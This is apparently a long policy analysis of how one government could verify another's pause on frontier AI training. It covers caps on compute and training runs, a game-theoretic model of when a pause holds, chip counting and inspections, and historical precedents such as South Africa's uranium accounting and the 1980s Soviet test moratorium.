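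Estimates of the pace of algorithmic progress vary widely. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) cites earlier work in which efficiency improved about threefold a year, but finds gains of 16-fold to 60-fold a year in models from 2023 to 2025. It forecast a 20-fold gain for the following year, with an 80% chance of a gain between 2-fold and 200-fold.

Suppose State A caps its runs at a third of their former size. The time that better methods need to cancel the cut is

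months = 12 × log(3) ÷ log(yearly gain)

The cap loses its effect after 12 months if the yearly gain is 3 times, in less than four and a half months if it is 20 times, and after 19 months if it is 2 times.

These rates may overstate the problem, since they measure how quickly computing requirements fall for a level of performance that some lab has already reached. A lab trying to go further may gain less, and small runs may gain less than large ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example of a design that improves efficiency by only 10% at 10²⁰ operations but fourfold at 10²⁵.

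*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) found slower progress in an experiment with small models. It combined public training methods and datasets from 2019 to 2025 in runs of up to 10¹⁹ operations. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. Together, these gains multiply to about 44 times in six years, or slightly less than a doubling each year. A very low cap would therefore probably stay effective for longer than one near the frontier. State B should also check whether State A is still collecting and filtering data, because a ban on research into model design would not cover the larger source of these gains.

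OpenAI's record shows how suddenly the pace of AI progress can change. In November 2026 the company published the *pretraining loss* of 13 models, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, here OpenAI's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the figures for METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models. On the logarithmic scale that OpenAI used, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026. From February 2026 it fell by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. A regulator who had set a cap based on the earlier trend would have been badly wrong within months. But both larger training runs and better methods lower the loss, so a fixed cap would not necessarily weaken seven times as fast.

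gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests a fairly ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of research at once, using computing capacity that had built up in the meantime. If that is right, the episode is bad news for a cap on runs. OpenAI had spent two years in roughly the position of a lab that may do research but may not train larger models, and it then used the accumulated gains in a few months. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, warn of the same build-up under any limit that leaves research on methods free. They add that spies could steal the stored progress in the meantime.

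A cap on pretraining alone would have missed most of OpenAI's progress from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2. The two models had similar losses although they came almost three years apart (Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Nearly all the improvement came from post-training and from models that reason at length before they answer.

State A could instead cap loss, by promising not to train a model that predicts text better than a certain level. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes loss as a shared measure for safety standards. The cap would still work if pretraining methods improved, since the lab would reach the limit sooner and have to stop. But it would not limit gains from post-training, because loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, which teaches models to solve scientific problems and write code, as Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring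 model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. A lab could also cheat by making a capable model score badly. Larsen and colleagues imagine a very capable model that never writes the letter Z and so scores infinitely badly on ordinary text. They think auditors would catch this trick but might miss subtler ones, though they still favour a loss limit as one part of a slowdown.

A loss limit would be much less useful to State B than to a domestic regulator, because only someone with access to the model can measure its loss. State B may be able to detect computing power from outside, since chips need buildings and electricity.

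### How governments could lose the ability to restrain AI

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, August 2026) sets out what a government would need to enforce a cap on training runs. It builds on a draft treaty from MIRI, where Barnett works. States would ban training above a threshold, move all large clusters into monitored data centres, and track new chips from the factory. They would also restrict research that undermines the threshold and let other states check their compliance. People could still use existing models that were not catastrophically dangerous.

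This arrangement works only while a dangerous model needs a large cluster and more computing than the threshold allows. Better methods weaken both conditions. So does distributed training, if each cluster is too small for anyone to monitor. Governments could respond by limiting how much memory an unmonitored cluster may have or by monitoring smaller clusters, which would mean tracking chips in many more places.

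Barnett lists fifteen ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and considers five of them almost impossible to reverse: continued progress in methods, the arrival of a much more efficient way to build AI, the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model, the release of such a model, and the release of AI systems that can survive without human help. Barnett also counts a model as dangerous if it can do enough AI research to help build something worse.

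If State A announces a cap on training runs after it has built a model that can do AI research, it can still use that model under the cap. Training the model might require 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. The weights of the largest openly available models take up only about a terabyte, and training leaves many copies behind, so State B could not rely on a promise to delete them. State B would therefore need to know how State A was using its chips for inference.

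Six of the remaining ways are hard to reverse, including the spread of chips to places governments can't track. Barnett notes that a state expecting a ban might stockpile chips first. State B should therefore check State A's purchases in the months before the announcement as well as after. Barnett thinks governments could still reverse the last four, which are successful tampering with chip monitors, lobbying by AI companies, refusal to allow inspections, and unwillingness to punish violations.

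These ratings are one researcher's judgements, and Barnett admits that nobody knows where the points of no return are. Barnett sees that uncertainty as a reason to act early, but a government that doubts the danger could see it as a reason to wait. Tracking chips now would still cost fairly little and would make a later cap easier to check.

### Gan's model of a pause

Unless State A also limits its chips, its compute will go on growing while training is paused. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, modelled the consequences for an agreement under which two countries pause together. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, assumes that:

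- One country leads by six months, as State A does in the invented case. Both stop trying to make their models more capable but continue safety research.
- Compute doubles every six months throughout the pause. Four times as much compute makes research only twice as fast, so each country's capacity for research doubles every year.
- The follower gets 81% of its initial progress from the leader's ideas. Because it has less to learn as the gap closes, it needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped, even though it is only six months behind.

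If State B broke the agreement on the first day, it would therefore catch up with State A in 12 months. If it waited a year, it would need 8.61 months, and if it waited two years, it would need only 5.74. State A's visible lead would be unchanged, but State B could do research four times as fast as at the start. These figures are State A's *response window*, the time it has to act between the start of State B's breakout and the point when the resulting lead is decisive.

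Gan then asks how long this window must be for the agreement to hold. In the example, each country values cooperation at 2.5, an open race at 1.0 and a successful secret breakout at 3.2. A country caught in time ends up in the open race. If the chance of being caught is *p*, cheating doesn't pay as long as

*p* × 1.0 + (1 − *p*) × 3.2 ≤ 2.5

so *p* must be at least 32%. A shorter window requires more monitoring to reach the same 32%. Cooperation is worth only 1.5 more than a race, so neither country will spend more than 1.5 on monitoring. At the cost Gan assumes, that buys enough monitoring only if the window lasts at least 6.89 months. State A's window shrinks to that length at month 18.9. From then on the governments could still deter cheating, but it would cost them more than the agreement was worth.

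If monitoring cost half as much, the two states could sustain the agreement until month 31.8, when too little of the planned 36-month pause would remain for State B to catch up. If monitoring cost twice as much, they could not sustain the agreement even at the start. If compute doubled every three months, they could sustain it until month 10.9, and if State A needed one month to restart its own programme, until month 14.8.

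The numbers are illustrative. The dates depend partly on assumptions about what each country values, and Gan says that no evidence guides those assumptions. A 32% chance of detection might be enough to discourage cheating, but a breakout would still succeed 68% of the time, which would hardly comfort a government that fears for its survival. Being overtaken would not necessarily ruin State A, either. In the model, State A still reaches the most advanced level of AI first after the pause ends, so State B's temporary lead matters only if State B can use it.

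State B has to worry about a breakout by State A, for which Gan's main example simply assumes a window of 12 months throughout. A variation lets that window shrink too. It treats State A's lead as decisive once State A has made as much progress as 12 months of full-speed work would have brought at the start. After *d* months of pause, State B's response window is then

window = 12 × log₂(1 + 2^(−*d*/12))

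This gives 12 months at the start, 7.0 after one year and 3.9 after two. The figure falls below the critical 6.89 months at month 12.4, about half a year earlier than in the main example.

### Why a limit on chips reassures for longer

The window in that formula shrinks only because State A keeps adding chips. The table extends the formula to slower growth, on the assumption that once State A broke out, it would ignore every limit and go back to doubling its compute every six months.

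| What State A limits during the pause | State B's window at the start | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs only | 12 months | 7.0 months | 3.9 months |
| Runs, with compute doubling once a year | 12 months | 9.3 months | 7.0 months |
| Runs, with total compute frozen | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |

With a cap on growth, State B's window shrinks to 6.89 months at about month 25, twice as late as with a cap on runs alone. With compute frozen, the window never gets that short. The calculation assumes that State A has stopped all research on capabilities. If State A kept finding better methods, the window would shrink even with frozen compute, though more slowly than if State A were also adding chips.

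A cap on total chips is also easier to check, because State B can follow purchases and construction without knowing a run's utilisation or where one run ends and the next begins. It would still need inspectors to count the chips on site. A racing government would lose more by accepting such a cap, since it would give up the compute it planned to use later as well as what it could use now.

A halting government might still refuse to freeze its chips, perhaps because its hospitals and companies need more inference each year. Suppose 40% of halting governments would accept a freeze, compared with 10% of the others. If State A accepts, State B's estimate of the probability of a halt should rise from 20% to 50%. If State A refuses, the estimate should fall only to 14%. State B should wait for deliveries to stop before raising its estimate to 50%, because State A gives up nothing by announcing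 a freeze until its next shipment of chips goes to someone else.

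## Judging an offer of inspection

State B needs to send people into State A's buildings to count the chips on site, and State A may announce early on that they are welcome. State A gives up nothing by making this offer until somebody arrives. State B should therefore treat the offer and actual access as separate evidence, and give the offer much less weight.

### Turning an offer into access

State B can find out what an offer is worth by asking six questions about it.

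| Question | An answer that costs a racing government little | An answer that would cost it a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Which sites? | The three seized campuses | Every site with AI chips, including military ones |
| How soon? | Once both governments agree on procedures | Within two weeks |
| Who chooses what inspectors see? | State A's officials | The inspectors, on the day |
| What may they bring? | Notebooks | Power meters and cameras that stay behind |
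| Can they demand to visit somewhere else? | Only if State A consents | Yes, at short notice |
| Must State B open its own labs first? | Yes | No, or both states start on the same day |

The fifth question concerns *challenge inspections*, in which one state names a suspicious site and the other has to let inspectors in. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand them at any facility in any member state, with no right of refusal, but Scher notes that no member has ever done so. If State A grants State B the right to demand such inspections, State B should use it early, even on a site it doesn't much suspect, to find out whether State A will let inspectors in.

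Reciprocity is harder to judge. An honest State A has good reason to fear that State B will race ahead while State A's development is halted, so it may fairly ask that both states open their labs at the same time. If it insists that State B go first, it could inspect State B's labs and then withdraw its own offer.

A racing government may also make a generous offer because it expects State B to refuse. It then looks open, and State B looks like the one with something to hide. Suppose a refused offer is worth 5 to a racing State A, and real inspections would cost it 60. If *q* is the chance that State B accepts, making the offer pays as long as

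(1 − *q*) × 5 > *q* × 60

so State A will bluff only if it puts the chance of acceptance below about 8%. But if it can accept, stall for months and back out at a cost of only 10, it will bluff whenever that chance is below a third. State B can therefore discourage empty offers by being known to accept them quickly and by insisting on a date.

A government may sincerely offer more inspection than it can accept. In the early 1980s, during negotiations with the Soviet Union over intermediate-range nuclear missiles, the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections of missile facilities. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, report that American officials later concluded they could not accept their own proposal, because Soviet inspectors would have learned too much about stealth technology, radar and industrial processes. The officials may not have thought the proposal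 through, and a government that has just seized a lab will have had even less time to do so.

Suppose 80% of governments that are halting development and 60% of those that aren't would offer inspections, but only 40% of the first group and 4% of the second would let foreign inspectors pick a building and walk into it within two weeks. If State B initially thinks there is a 20% chance of a halt, the offer should raise its estimate to 25%, and a visit like this should raise it to 71%.

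### What inspectors could do at the three campuses

Once inside, the inspectors would start by counting. State A gives them a list of its chips by building and serial number, and they compare it with the manufacturers' sales records and with what is in the racks. They don't have to look at all 2 million chips. If a share *m* of the listed chips is missing and the inspectors check *n* of them at random,

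chance of finding a gap = 1 − (1 − *m*)ⁿ

If 1% of the chips (20,000) are missing, checking 300 gives inspectors a 95% chance of finding at least one gap. If only 0.1% are missing, they need to check about 3,000 for the same chance. The inspectors have to choose the chips themselves, and they should visit all three campuses at about the same time so that State A can't truck chips between them. Cameras and guards at the exits can then keep the chips where they are.

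Inspectors would next check the hardware. They can confirm that a chip is the declared type, but Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, point out that any technique capable of revealing an advanced chip's whole structure would destroy the chip. Inspectors can check the cables more easily. Scher and Thiergart suggest letting a group of chips, for example 128, exchange data quickly among themselves while limiting the data rate in and out of the group to a level that is enough for inference but not for a large training run. The method needs only minor changes to existing equipment and doesn't require inspectors to see State A's code, so it would suit State A if it says it has switched its chips to inference.

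The inspectors could then install instruments. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes network taps, which intercept data passing between chips so that analysts can compare it with the work State A has declared. It also describes sensors that measure power use and similar quantities to estimate how much computing took place. With State A's permission, State B could also install the fast power meter that Kimpson and colleagues' training detector needs.

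Inspectors can check what the chips computed by re-running some of the work. State A first hands over a *cryptographic commitment* for each job, a short string calculated from the job's code and data. The string doesn't reveal the code or data, but it will no longer match if State A changes them later. The inspectors then pick jobs at random. State A supplies the real code and data for those jobs to a secure data centre that both states trust, where a computer checks them against the strings and repeats part of the work. The formula for missing chips also applies here. If State A has misdescribed 5% of its jobs, re-running 60 of them gives a 95% chance of catching at least one, provided that the re-run always exposes a false description.

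The inspectors then add up the chip-hours they have confirmed. Two million chips provide 1.44 billion chip-hours in a 30-day month, so if the inspectors can account for 95%, 72 million are left unaccounted for. At 40% utilisation, that is enough for about 10²⁶ operations. At that rate, State A would need almost ten months to train a model with 10²⁷ operations in secret, but only seven hours to exceed the 10²⁴ limit in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty. A stricter halt therefore requires more thorough inspections.

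Code review can reveal research that power readings would miss. To protect State A's methods, an AI system could read the code and report only breaches, such as a new training algorithm. Inspectors would also want to interview staff, as the Chemical Weapons Convention allows at chemical sites. Scher suggests that an interviewee's own government might oversee the interview to prevent misconduct, but few employees of a newly seized lab would contradict their government with one of its officials in the room. Inspectors would probably learn more by asking many employees the same mundane questions separately, such as which halls were busy in March, and looking for inconsistent answers.

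State A can avoid much of this work by turning the chips off, because it is far easier to confirm that a chip is off than to find out what it is computing. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would require this wherever other checks couldn't give enough assurance, and inspectors would keep confirming that the hardware stayed off. A government that has really stopped training would lose only the inference the chips could have done, while a racing government would lose the chips it needs for training. If State A invites inspectors but insists on keeping every data hall running, State B should ask it to explain what it is using them for.

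### Which checks are ready

State B would have to judge the seizure with whatever verification methods existed at the time. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart found that the vast majority of the methods they reviewed needed years of research before they could be used, though physical access could often substitute for the missing technology. In July 2025, Harack and colleagues judged that governments could not yet verify compliance with rules about what data centres compute, but probably could after a few years of intense work.

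| Method | How soon it could work | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips and watching them with cameras | At once, given access | Chips that never reached a declared site |
| Confirming that chips are switched off | At once, given access | Other chips somewhere else |
| Interviews and whistleblower channels | At once | Loyal staff and good liars |
| Limits on links between groups of chips | After minor changes to equipment | Tampering, or training methods that need little communication |
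| Network taps and power sensors | Months to about three years | Devices that one side has secretly altered |
| Re-running declared work | After both states build a trusted data centre | Code and data designed to pass a partial re-run |
| New security features inside chips | At least two years, plus over a year to replace old chips | Attacks by a well-funded state |

The wide range for taps and sensors comes from two estimates of somewhat different devices. Harack and colleagues think governments might design, build and install simple equipment outside the chip in as little as several months, because it doesn't need the most advanced manufacturing and both sides can examine it. Scher and Thiergart allow one to two years to develop a secure processor in a tamper-proof enclosure, and another year to make enough of them and fit them to existing chips. The shorter estimate seems more realistic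 for a plain power meter. All of these times run from the day work starts, so waiting doesn't shorten them.

Baker and colleagues hope that states will eventually have six largely independent layers of checks, each able to verify compliance by itself. One would use features built into the chips, two would use external devices, and the other three would rely on whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. Until much more research is done, a determined state could probably evade the three technical layers. That leaves the three that rely on people, which may not work well.

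For now, the valuable part of an offer is State A's willingness to let inspectors in. State A could sincerely promise elaborate monitoring technology and still have nothing to install for a year. State B should give that promise little weight and ask to inspect the server racks this week.

### The completeness problem

If the inspectors find every listed chip where State A said it was, they have confirmed that State A's list is *correct*, but not that it is *complete*. The *completeness problem* is the difficulty of showing that no undeclared site, chip or model exists.

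Harack and colleagues trace the difficulty to the fact that State A can prove it has a data centre by letting inspectors in, but can't prove in the same way that it has no others. They describe three ways inspectors deal with this. Inspectors ask for detailed declarations, because a specific claim can be shown to be false. They search separately for anything the declarations leave out. They also track inputs that are in limited supply, such as chips, because each chip they account for is one fewer that could be in a hidden building.

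This third method is only as accurate as the sales records. If records of State A's purchases are accurate to within 5%, up to 100,000 chips could be missing from a total of 2 million without anyone noticing. A hidden site with that many chips could do about 10²⁶ operations a month, as much as the unconfirmed 5% in the earlier example.

The same subtraction doesn't work for model weights, because State A can make any number of copies. Inspectors can hope to show that State A has too few chips to train a dangerous new model, but not that it has destroyed every copy of an old one.

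### South Africa's uranium

The best-documented attempt to solve the completeness problem was in South Africa. The country secretly built six nuclear weapons and made the uranium core for a seventh. Its government stopped production in November 1989, and President F. W. de Klerk ordered the weapons dismantled in February 1990. By 6 September 1991 workers had melted down all the weapons' highly enriched uranium and returned it to the civilian atomic energy corporation. Ten days later South Africa's inspection agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) came into force.

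That October, South Africa gave the agency an inventory of its nuclear material without mentioning that it had ever built a bomb. Rumours of a weapons programme had long circulated, and the Belfer Center explains that they were one reason the IAEA's member states asked the agency to verify that the inventory was complete.

Inspectors did this by adding up the uranium. Natural uranium contains a small, known share of uranium-235, which bombs need. An enrichment plant separates natural uranium into one stream with more uranium-235 and another with less, but it can't create or destroy any, so the amounts going in and coming out must match. At first the figures didn't. IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) describes how a team went through many thousands of operating records, including reports on chemical losses peculiar to the plant that had made the bomb material, until the discrepancy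 there fell within normal uncertainty. By September 1993 inspectors had made 22 trips and carried out more than 150 inspections.

In September 1992 the agency said it had found no evidence that the inventory was incomplete. Six months later de Klerk publicly disclosed the bombs. Both statements could be true because all the uranium was on the list by then. But the inspectors had worked in the country for well over a year before its government disclosed that uranium they were counting had been used in bombs. If inspectors report that State A's list is in order, State B should remember that they may know very little about what State A did before the list existed.

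After the announcement, South Africa let the team into every building it asked to see, including some the team had identified itself. But the government had already destroyed most of the secret documents and had never kept some records, such as those for the natural and depleted uranium used in experimental devices. The IAEA concluded that all the weapons-grade uranium had been returned and that it had no information suggesting undeclared facilities. According to South African History Online, the agency confirmed the dismantlement on 19 August 1994, almost three years after the first inventory. It could still say only that it had found no sign of anything missing.

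State A's chips come from a handful of factories and its large data centres are hard to hide, which would help inspectors. But they couldn't tell by looking at a chip whether it spent last month training or idle, whereas uranium enrichment leaves a physical product they can weigh. A government that is halting development should therefore preserve its computing logs, power records and purchase contracts from the first day, before it has decided whether to show them to anyone. Iraq destroyed banned weapons without keeping proper records, which made it much harder to convince inspectors that the weapons were gone.

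South Africa's case also shows how proof and safety can conflict. The IAEA team recommended destroying the remaining drawings and components that could help someone else build a bomb, but wanted the archive kept for another three months in case questions came up. State A would face the same choice over a dangerous model. Deleting the training records at once would keep thieves from using them but would also leave inspectors unable to check them.

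South Africa had no rival waiting to respond within weeks. With a six-month lead at stake, State B can't wait three years for an answer and will have to act on a partial count.

### Why an honest government may refuse

State A might refuse to let inspectors in even if it is keeping a halt. Coe and Vaynman argue that the inspections that would show State B that the halt is real might also teach State B how to defeat State A.

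They set out the problem in a model in which one state may secretly arm and the other may inspect it. A deal has to meet a transparency requirement: as in Gan's model, the chance of being caught must be high enough to deter cheating. Leaving out a discount for the future, State A has no reason to cheat if

[*s* + *d* × (1 − *s*)] × loss ≥ *s* × gain − cost

Here *s* is the chance that secret work succeeds in a given month, and *d* is the chance that State B detects the work if it hasn't yet succeeded. The loss is what State A forfeits when the deal collapses, the gain is what a successful breakout is worth, and the cost is what State A spends on trying. If *s* is 20%, the loss is 10, the gain is 50 and the cost is 2, State B needs at least a 75% chance of detection each month. If the gain were 30, it would need only 25%.

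The deal's security requirement also limits how open State A can be. Beyond some level of openness, State B learns so much that it would do better to attack or race than to keep the deal. If that happens once inspections are thorough enough to detect cheating 60% of the time, and State A stands to gain 30 from a breakout, a deal is possible with detection anywhere between 25% and 60%. If State A stands to gain 50, no deal is possible. More trust in State A's present leaders wouldn't help, because the problem is what State B could do with the information.

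Inspectors might learn three things that could harm State A. Anyone who gets into the right computer could copy the weights. Code and training records would reveal the lab's methods, which could speed up State B's programme. A map of the cooling plant, power lines and guard posts would also show State B what to attack.

Seizing the lab makes these problems worse. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be safest at civilian sites that hold few other secrets, and most frontier labs fit that description before a seizure. Afterwards, they may house soldiers, spies and military models. A halting government that hopes to admit inspectors should keep its military and intelligence work somewhere else.

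States have also refused inspections to hide weakness. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of its land and air forces partly because they would have exposed its shortage of supplies, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". French leaders who learned of the shortage might have doubted Britain's promise to defend them. Similarly, if State A has halted development for months, it may not want its allies or State B to see how little of its lead is left.

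A refusal is therefore weaker evidence than a visit. On the invented figures above, 60% of halting governments would refuse inspectors on such demanding terms, as would 96% of the others. If State A refuses, State B should lower its estimate of the chance of a halt only from 20% to about 14%.

How much of history this trade-off explains is debatable. Coe and Vaynman find it in arms races that account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. But a government can always cite security when it refuses inspections for some other reason. State B can test that excuse by asking for more limited inspections.

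### Asking for less

*Managed access* lets inspectors answer one question while seeing as little else as possible. It saved the talks that led to the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. The United States had proposed inspecting any site at any time, but later asked for access to a single missile production facility. American negotiators also devised a sensor for the facility's exit that could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Both sides knew the Soviet Union could still hide some violations, but they thought the scheme was good enough to sign the treaty.

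The Soviet leadership had also changed its mind about the danger, coming to believe that its generals opposed inspections largely to conceal waste and incompetence. In a later book, Vaynman argues that upheavals such as a change of leader can make arms control possible, and that states which expect to be deceived may then take a chance on an agreement with intensive inspections. Seizing a lab might be such an upheaval, particularly if it removes executives who opposed outside scrutiny.

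At State A's campuses, managed access might mean that inspectors can count chips, follow cables and read power meters but can't use the computers. The institute's draft treaty takes a similar approach to sensitive sites, with more automated checks and less physical access for foreigners. These limits would protect the weights and methods quite well. They would do less to protect information useful for targeting the sites, but State B's satellites have probably photographed the three campuses already, so a visit would add little. Military sites whose location is secret are a much harder case, because a visit would reveal where they are.

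Both states could instead send in a third party to report only whether State A was keeping its word. Coe and Vaynman accept that this removes the trade-off in principle. In practice, each state has to believe that the inspectors are impartial and that the other side hasn't recruited any of them. The United States reportedly recruited some of the United Nations inspectors in Iraq. A neutral country with a competent technical agency might satisfy both states, but if it has few AI specialists, it may have to borrow them from the countries it is inspecting.

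Privacy-preserving checks are designed to take people out of the process. In the scheme that Harack and colleagues describe, State B sends its secret tests and State A sends its secret code and data to a neutral data centre that the two states have built and secured together. Its computers release only the result. Some advanced chips already have *confidential computing*, which hides data from whoever operates the machine, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could withstand an attack by a leading state. Harack and colleagues concede that no version will be perfect. The two states would also need to start building the data centre jointly before the crisis in which they wanted to use it.

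State B can learn something from how State A responds to a smaller request. A government that rejects "anytime anywhere" inspections may be protecting its weights. If it also rejects a power meter outside the fence, which would reveal neither weights nor methods, the need to protect them is no longer a good explanation for its refusals.

### Seismometers in Kazakhstan

A Soviet halt to nuclear testing in the 1980s shows how a few instruments can help a rival check whether a halt is real. Gorbachev stopped all Soviet tests on 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, and invited the United States to do the same. He extended the moratorium several times, and it lasted until February 1987.

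The Reagan administration dismissed the Soviet halt in nuclear testing as propaganda. Officials said that the Soviet Union had just finished a burst of tests and could easily pause, while the United States still had new warheads to test. They also argued that nobody could verify a ban on small explosions. Distant seismometers would have picked up any large Soviet test, so the dispute was mostly about how much Moscow gave up by halting and what the halt might conceal. That July, Reagan had invited Soviet experts to bring instruments to Nevada and measure an American test. Moscow declined because it wanted to end the tests, and measuring one would have implied that they could continue.

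In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, a private American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up seismic stations near each country's main nuclear test site. American seismologists had their first instruments running in Kazakhstan that July, within about 200 kilometres of the Soviet site, which had been among the most secret places in the country.

The seismometers could record an explosion without revealing anything about the bomb's design, so they posed little threat to Soviet security. Their data showed that the hard rock of eastern Kazakhstan carries seismic waves very well. This strengthened the case that stations inside the country could detect quite small explosions, and made it harder to argue that a test ban was impossible to verify. In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to stop funding all but the smallest American tests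 for a year if the Soviet Union also held back and accepted monitoring, but it dropped the measure before the Reykjavik summit that autumn.

The stations did not change the administration's other objections, which had nothing to do with verification, and the United States went on testing. When the Soviet Union resumed its own tests, the American scientists had to switch off their instruments during each explosion. The stations had more effect in the longer term. In 1988 each government let the other's scientists measure a nuclear explosion at its own test site, and in 1990 the two countries ratified a treaty they had signed in 1974 to limit the size of tests.

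State A could do something similar within weeks by letting a few foreign engineers install power meters at its three campuses. The meters wouldn't rule out a hidden site or prove that State A had halted for good. State B should settle in advance what happens to the meters if training resumes. Even if State A kept the right to switch them off, State B would know the day it did so and could start counting its response window from then.

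## Interpreting secrecy and silence

If State A refuses the meters and explains nothing, or if State B learns of the seizure only months later, State B has to judge State A's intentions from its secrecy. State B will probably think a secretive government is less likely to be halting development than an open one, and it will usually be right. Whether it should go further and assume that State A is speeding up depends on how many governments that really were halting would also have kept quiet.

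### Why silence can count as bad news

Economists have a strong argument for assuming the worst about silence. In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom considered a seller who can prove how good a product is, and a buyer who knows the seller can. They concluded that sellers with good news would prove it, so the buyer should treat a silent seller as having the worst possible product.

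The same reasoning applies to a halt. Suppose State A is equally likely to have cut its training by 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, and can prove the true figure at no cost. If State A would stay silent whatever the figure, State B would assume the average cut, 50%. State A would therefore gain by publishing proof if it had cut 75% or 100%. State B would then know that silence meant a cut of at most 50%, and would assume the new average, 25%. This gives State A a reason to publish a 50% cut, which lowers the average to 12.5% and gives it a reason to publish a 25% cut as well. State A therefore stays silent only if it has cut nothing.

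State B could then take silence to mean that State A is racing at full speed, even without any prejudice against State A. But this argument holds only if State A has proof, can safely share it, and State B knows that State A has it. After a seizure, any of these conditions can fail.

### Why an honest government might keep quiet

State A may be unable to prove that it has halted development. In the first week, its officials may not know which training runs were under way, and a photograph of a quiet data hall would convince nobody. Most of the instruments that could verify a halt don't exist yet or need months to install. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the government is unable to prove a halt or unwilling to.

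Disclosure can also be dangerous, even apart from what inspectors might learn about the weights or the layout of the sites. If State A announces that it stopped because its model had found a way to break a common form of encryption, every other lab learns that the problem can be solved and roughly where to look. A government that halted out of fear has more reason to worry about this than one that never took the danger seriously, so it may want to say less about what alarmed it.

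Finally, State B may not know about the seizure, in which case State A can avoid awkward questions by saying nothing. But once State B finds out, it will probably regard the months of silence as concealment, even though it never asked for an explanation.

### How far silence should move the odds

State B can put a number on silence with the method it uses for other evidence:

likelihood ratio of silence = (1 − share of halting governments that would disclose) ÷ (1 − share of the others that would)

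The starting odds of a halt are again 1 to 4, a 20% chance. Suppose 70% of halting governments would publish convincing evidence, and 10% of the others would manage to publish something that looked like it. Silence is then one-third as likely from a halting government as from any other (0.3 ÷ 0.9), so it lowers the odds to 1 to 12 and the chance of a halt to about 8%.

Now suppose the evidence is so dangerous that only 20% of halting governments would publish it. The ratio becomes 0.8 ÷ 0.9, and the same silence lowers State B's estimate of the chance of a halt only to about 18%.

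As with a refused inspection, the absence of evidence means little if few honest governments would have given it.

Silence becomes more informative with time, because an honest government gradually runs out of practical excuses. The figures below are invented, like the others.

| Time since the seizure | Halting governments that would have disclosed by then | Others that would have | Chance of a halt if State A is still silent |
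|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 10% | 2% | 19% |
| 1 month | 40% | 6% | 14% |
| 3 months | 70% | 10% | 8% |

State B can shorten the wait by asking for something small and safe to share, such as a reading from one power meter, because State A can then no longer excuse its silence by saying that nobody asked.

### The case for assuming the worst

Offensive realists, who believe that great powers must compete for power to be safe, would tell State B to skip this calculation. They argue that no higher authority can rescue a state that trusts the wrong neighbour, and that no government can know another's intentions for certain. On this view, State B should act as if State A were certainly hostile, however unlikely that is. An explanation from State A would make little difference, because a hostile government could offer one too.

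Offensive realists also doubt that an honest government can find a gesture that distinguishes it from a hostile one. They argue that a hostile government can copy any gesture safe enough for an honest government to risk, and that an honest government won't dare to make one that is too dangerous to copy. Yoder and Haynes call this the Goldilocks problem.

Andrew Kydd's reply relies on costly signals. A hostile government that cooperates also gives up the chance to exploit the other side, so there should always be some level of risk that only an honest government would accept. A rational State B can't ignore a government that accepts such a risk, because doing so is evidence of honesty.

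The advice to assume the worst also leaves out the harm of mistaking a halt for a race. State B is more likely to make that mistake if it always prepares for a race.

Yoder and Haynes tested Kydd's model at Purdue University with 321 people, almost all undergraduates, and collected 8,046 observations over 18 sessions. In each game, they paired two players at random and secretly made each one "benign" or "hostile". In the second of two rounds, a benign player earned $1 if both players cooperated and $0.67 for exploiting a partner who cooperated. For a hostile player, these two amounts were reversed. Anyone who cooperated with an uncooperative partner got nothing, and each player got $0.33 if neither cooperated.

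The first round worked the same way, but its stakes ranged from one-fifth of the second round's stakes to twice as much. Players knew their own type and the chance that their partner was benign, which was one-third, one-half or two-thirds. Between the rounds, they guessed their partner's type, earning $0.50 if they were right, and said how confident they were.

The effects went in the direction Kydd predicted. As the first round became riskier, hostile players stopped cooperating sooner than benign ones, so cooperation became better evidence that a player was benign. The share of cooperative moves that came from benign players rose from less than 60% at the lowest stakes to nearly 85% at the highest. Pairs of benign players were most likely to end up cooperating when the first round was moderately risky.

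The effects were much smaller than expected, though. The model predicted that benign pairs would always cooperate in the second round under 14 of the 18 combinations of stakes and trust. Their highest cooperation rate was just over 40% with all trust levels combined, and 54% when trust was high. When trust was low, they failed to cooperate 60–80% of the time even at moderate stakes.

Many players were more suspicious than they had reason to be. When a benign player should have cooperated in the first round, 43.4% of decisions were refusals. With high trust and first-round stakes set at 0.6 of the second round's, cooperating in the first round was worth $0.91 on average, while refusing was worth $0.65. The suspicious players were also worse at guessing their partner's type, getting it right 65% of the time, compared with 79% for players who cooperated. After seeing a partner cooperate, they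 raised their estimate that the partner was benign by 19 percentage points, compared with 25 for the others.

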